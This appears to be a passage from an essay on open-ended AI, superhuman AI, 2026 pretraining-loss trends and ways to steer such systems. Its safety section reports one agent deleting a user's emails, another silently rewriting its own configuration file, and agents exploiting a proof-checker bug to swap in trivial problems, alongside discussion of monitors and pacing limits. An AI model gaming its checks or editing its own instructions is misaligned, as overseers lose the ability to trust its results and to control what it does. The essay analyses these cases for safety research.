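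By these criteria, none of these systems is clearly open-ended on its own. The company loops and the mathematics have the best claim to continuing novelty, but people keep supplying both with goals. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That could include an enormous range of work, including much of AI research, but people could still have to decide what is worth testing.

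Some systems generate their own problems. OMNI-EPIC writes new environments, the warriors in Digital Red Queen become each other's opponents, and the agents in TerraLingua leave notes for later agents to build on. So far, these systems have done this only in small simulated worlds, where it matters little whether a problem is worth solving.

Mathematics has no such boundary, and the choice of problems there is now in dispute. Henry Wilton, in the reactions that Proofs and Prompts collected, describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and complains that OpenAI didn't explain how it selected its list. Nicholas Williams points out in the same collection that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges colleagues to stop asking what will happen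 to mathematics and decide what they want to happen. The 2026 results don't test whether an AI could also pose good conjectures, because the most celebrated of them answer questions that people had already asked.

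## Does superhuman AI need open-endedness, and could people steer it?

People had already posed most of the problems that AI systems solved in 2026. Hughes and colleagues had argued two years earlier that a superhuman AI would have to go further and keep making discoveries of its own. Their argument has three premises:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, so it must be able to discover things that no human could.
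2. Discovery takes continual interaction with evidence. Somebody has to propose explanations, test them and build on the ones that survive.
3. A dataset collected in advance can't supply this interaction.

They conclude that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that training on ever larger datasets is unlikely to make it so.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise depends on what counts as a task. A machine could outperform people at every job they do today and still run out of new ideas. If the list of tasks includes discovery without end, the conclusion is nearly true by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a finite standard, in which a superhuman AI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A system could meet this standard and then level off, so it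 would need to be open-ended only for a limited time.

The conclusion also overlooks that open-endedness depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues accept that a system stops being open-ended for people once its products become too complex for them to learn from. Such a system could still be superhuman, so not every superhuman AI has to be open-ended for people, though every superhuman AI that people would want may have to be.

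The second premise is easiest to defend for the natural sciences. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI might propose physical laws at digital speed but could confirm them only as fast as chemical reactions and experiments allow. Mathematics doesn't need experiments, but checking a proof also provides a kind of evidence, because the proof can turn out to be wrong.

Such checks can greatly reduce the number of attempts a discovery takes. Suppose a discovery takes the form of a 1,000-word argument, and a model has an even chance of getting each word right. It would produce the whole argument about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. If it could check every ten words and keep the correct ones, each stretch of ten would take 1,024 attempts on average, and the whole argument about 102,000. This reduction disappears if nobody can tell a good first step from a bad one, which is often the case with a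 new concept.

Hughes and colleagues state the third premise cautiously. Any superhuman AI will have learned from a finite amount of data, so in principle somebody could have collected that data beforehand. They doubt anyone could do this efficiently, because people seldom keep a full record of how their ideas developed.

Genewein and colleagues support this doubt with a thought experiment. They imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity. The model would lack both modern concepts and the chance to do experiments, so the example can't show which matters more.

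Cao and Yang cite a more formal limit, from Salman Avestimehr and colleagues. If retraining never makes a previously impossible output possible, a system working alone can't discover anything outside the range of outputs it started with. However, a language model that samples without restrictions gives every string of text some chance of appearing. A discovery may still be too unlikely ever to appear, as in the calculation above, but good feedback can make it more likely.

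The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute the third premise, because current models learn from more than collected text. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the first stage or more.

### A property of the system or a way to build it?

Hughes and colleagues claim that every superhuman AI is open-ended. They also think the fastest path to one will combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms, though they present their suggested methods as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Even if the first claim is true, it doesn't follow that engineers should build a superhuman AI with an open-ended algorithm such as POET.

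Genewein and colleagues describe a route to superhuman AI that doesn't require training any system with an open-ended algorithm. If individual AI systems level off at the ability of an average person, developers could still run millions of copies and organize them like a company or a research field. The group might become superhuman through scale alone, and it might even be open-ended, as human societies seem to be. Genewein and colleagues leave open which problems such groups could solve.

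They also give a general reason to expect open-ended search to work. If prediction is a search through hypotheses and planning is a search through possible courses of action, a suitable open-ended search should improve at both as its computing power grows. In practice, an exhaustive search soon needs too much computing power, so designers build in assumptions about where good answers lie. Chess engines, for example, examine only a tiny part of the possible games. But these assumptions can exclude some answers entirely, and more computing power won't find them unless somebody changes the design. The argument is about what a search could do with enormous resources, so it doesn't show that open-ended search is the best use of limited ones.

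In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argues for pursuing general AI through AI-generating algorithms, which would endlessly produce new environments together with agents that can solve them. Clune expects general AI to emerge eventually as a solution to one or more of these environments. The precedent is evolution on Earth, which produced human intelligence without being directed toward it.

We can learn little from that precedent about how often evolution leads to general intelligence, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did, even if such planets are rare.

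Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) raise a different objection in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*. Nobody knows exactly how to build an AI-generating algorithm, and it might produce a large population of specialists, each good at its own challenge. POET's walkers were specialists of this kind, each trained on its own obstacle course. Jiang and colleagues would instead direct the process towards a single agent that matches or beats all others in general ability. Cao and Yang add that in systems like POET, designers still largely decide what counts as new, solvable or interesting.

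Hughes and colleagues offer a partial answer to these problems. A foundation model would supply general knowledge and a sense of what people find interesting, and an open-ended algorithm would use both to search for something new. This is more practical than repeating evolution from the beginning, but the model's blind spots would also limit the search.

### Did progress from passive data level off?

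In 2024, Hughes and colleagues forecast that the improvement of foundation models "trained on passive data by scaling alone will soon plateau". This forecast can be partly checked against figures OpenAI published two years later.

The figures concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then test it on text it has not seen:

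log-perplexity = −(1/N) · [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 0. This number is also called the pretraining loss.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record, measured on the company's own code. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from this kind of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

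| Point in OpenAI's record | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to this record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would take more than three and a half years at the first rate and about six months at the second.

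Raschka (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in the title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. However, the forecast would have looked much better at the end of 2025. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to only about 0.07 over the roughly three years before the change, slightly less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The forecast was wrong if it meant that pretraining would soon stop improving. But Hughes and colleagues were writing only about scaling, and a falling loss doesn't show how much of the gain came from larger training runs rather than better methods.

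In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests one explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and quickly increased the size of its training runs. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the leading explanation until someone offers a better one. If it's right, new methods deserve much of the credit, though the larger training runs are still evidence against the forecast.

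Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who also thinks more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

Better data could be another cause. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data gains came from wider collection and better filtering, so the text was still passive, but the gains didn't come from scaling alone. The experiment was small and ended before the acceleration of 2026, so it can't explain that change.

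Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. This fits the view of Hughes and colleagues that passive data isn't enough, though their forecast of a plateau looks poor.

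A direct test of the forecast would keep the methods and the kind of data from 2024 and add only computing power and more text. If the loss kept falling, that would show the model was getting better at predicting human text, but not whether this is enough for superhuman AI.

### Who is trying to build it?

Sakana AI has made open-ended self-improvement an explicit goal. It has set up a laboratory in Tokyo for recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to improve the AI that does the improving. The company plans to start with models designed for agents and use them to run an automated scientist. This would then help build better models, until agents write, test and verify the code of their own underlying models. Sakana AI wants to do this with modest computing power, partly because Japan has less of it than the largest American and Chinese developers. It presents this as a way for more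 countries to build advanced AI.

The large American developers also use AI to speed up their research, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is more wary of the same goal. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because of the uncertainties about alignment (getting AI to act as people intend).

### Can anyone direct a system made to surprise?

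Engineers normally make a system safer by specifying what it should do and testing whether it does. Neither step works well for an open-ended system, because its users want results they couldn't have described beforehand, and a test that covers today's results may be irrelevant to later ones. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses this tension between control and creativity.

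Sheth and colleagues develop the point in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They define the risk of a future artifact A as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at time t:

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

Here h(A) is the harm and Mₜ is the observer's knowledge. An artifact is acceptable if its risk is at most a threshold ε. Safety certification fails if one artifact passes but a later one's risk exceeds ε.

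Suppose the threshold is 1, and an observer today expects a harm of 0.2 from artifact 10 and 3 from artifact 50. By this definition certification fails, because approving artifact 10 doesn't show that artifact 50 is safe. But the observer can already predict this problem. It would be more dangerous if the observer expected a harm of 0.2 from artifact 50 and the true figure were 3. Surprise is worrying because of cases like this, but the formula doesn't cover them.

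The argument applies mainly to systems that can act in the world or produce dangerous knowledge. Novelty alone does not make a system dangerous, because a system could produce surprising but harmless mathematics forever.

Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents with OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. One agent lost an instruction to ask for confirmation when it condensed its memory, and began deleting the user's emails. Another set up a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was clearly open-ended, and the first incident was caused by a memory failure rather than a search for novelty. The second is closer to the concern, because the agent changed the instructions that were supposed to guide it.

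They also argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. This is plausible when every result needs human inspection, but they don't prove that it always holds. For instance, a faster and more reliable checking program could make a system safer without making it slower or less inventive.

Hughes and colleagues warn that without direction, an open-ended system might spend its time on obscure theorems or useless proteins. But a system given a fixed objective can discard the stepping stones that lead to the best results, as the maze experiments with novelty search showed. No one yet knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

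### Building understanding into the search

Hughes and colleagues reply that open-ended systems should be designed from the start so that people can understand and direct them. One reason is their definition, under which a system must remain learnable to people to be open-ended for them. They suggest preferring systems that explain themselves or aim to teach their observers, and that alert people to unexpected and important results. A model inside the system could stand in for the human observer and guide the search towards things people would find new and could learn from.

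This makes safety and usefulness overlap, but it doesn't enforce either. A system that people can no longer follow no longer meets the definition, but it can keep running. A program that estimates what people can understand may also be wrong, and a search that optimizes for high ratings from it will tend to find outputs that it wrongly rates as understandable.

Sheth and colleagues suggest adding safety to the minimal criterion for reproduction. The advantage over a safety score is that candidates that pass don't have to compete to be the safest, so they can still vary in other ways. But a very strict safety test might also stop the search. In Chromaria, creatures hardly changed when they had to match their surroundings very closely.

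They also propose limiting how far each artifact may depart from behaviour that people know to be safe. Within a fixed boundary, the system will eventually run out of new things to produce, but if the boundary moves with each approved artifact, small changes can add up. After 100 steps of 0.1 units in the same direction, the system is 10 units from where it began. Limiting how much complexity may increase at each step would at least give people time to study what has changed, but somebody would still have to compare the latest artifact with the first.

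Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues that shows both the danger and a possible defence. A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. But some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. They had no power to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters, and Paglieri and colleagues think such powers could have contained the problem. This is encouraging for oversight by AI, but it is only one case, and for such oversight to work, the agents that object would also have to resist persuasion and collusion.

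Steering is harder if the system can change its own standards. Cao and Yang think open-ended innovation requires this ability, but they acknowledge that such a system could drift from its original goals or learn to satisfy its own tests without achieving anything useful. They therefore want human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start, though they consider how to design those limits an open problem.

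People could also control the pace from outside. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A limit on loss alone would also not cover improvements outside the model, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine made to the software around its language model.
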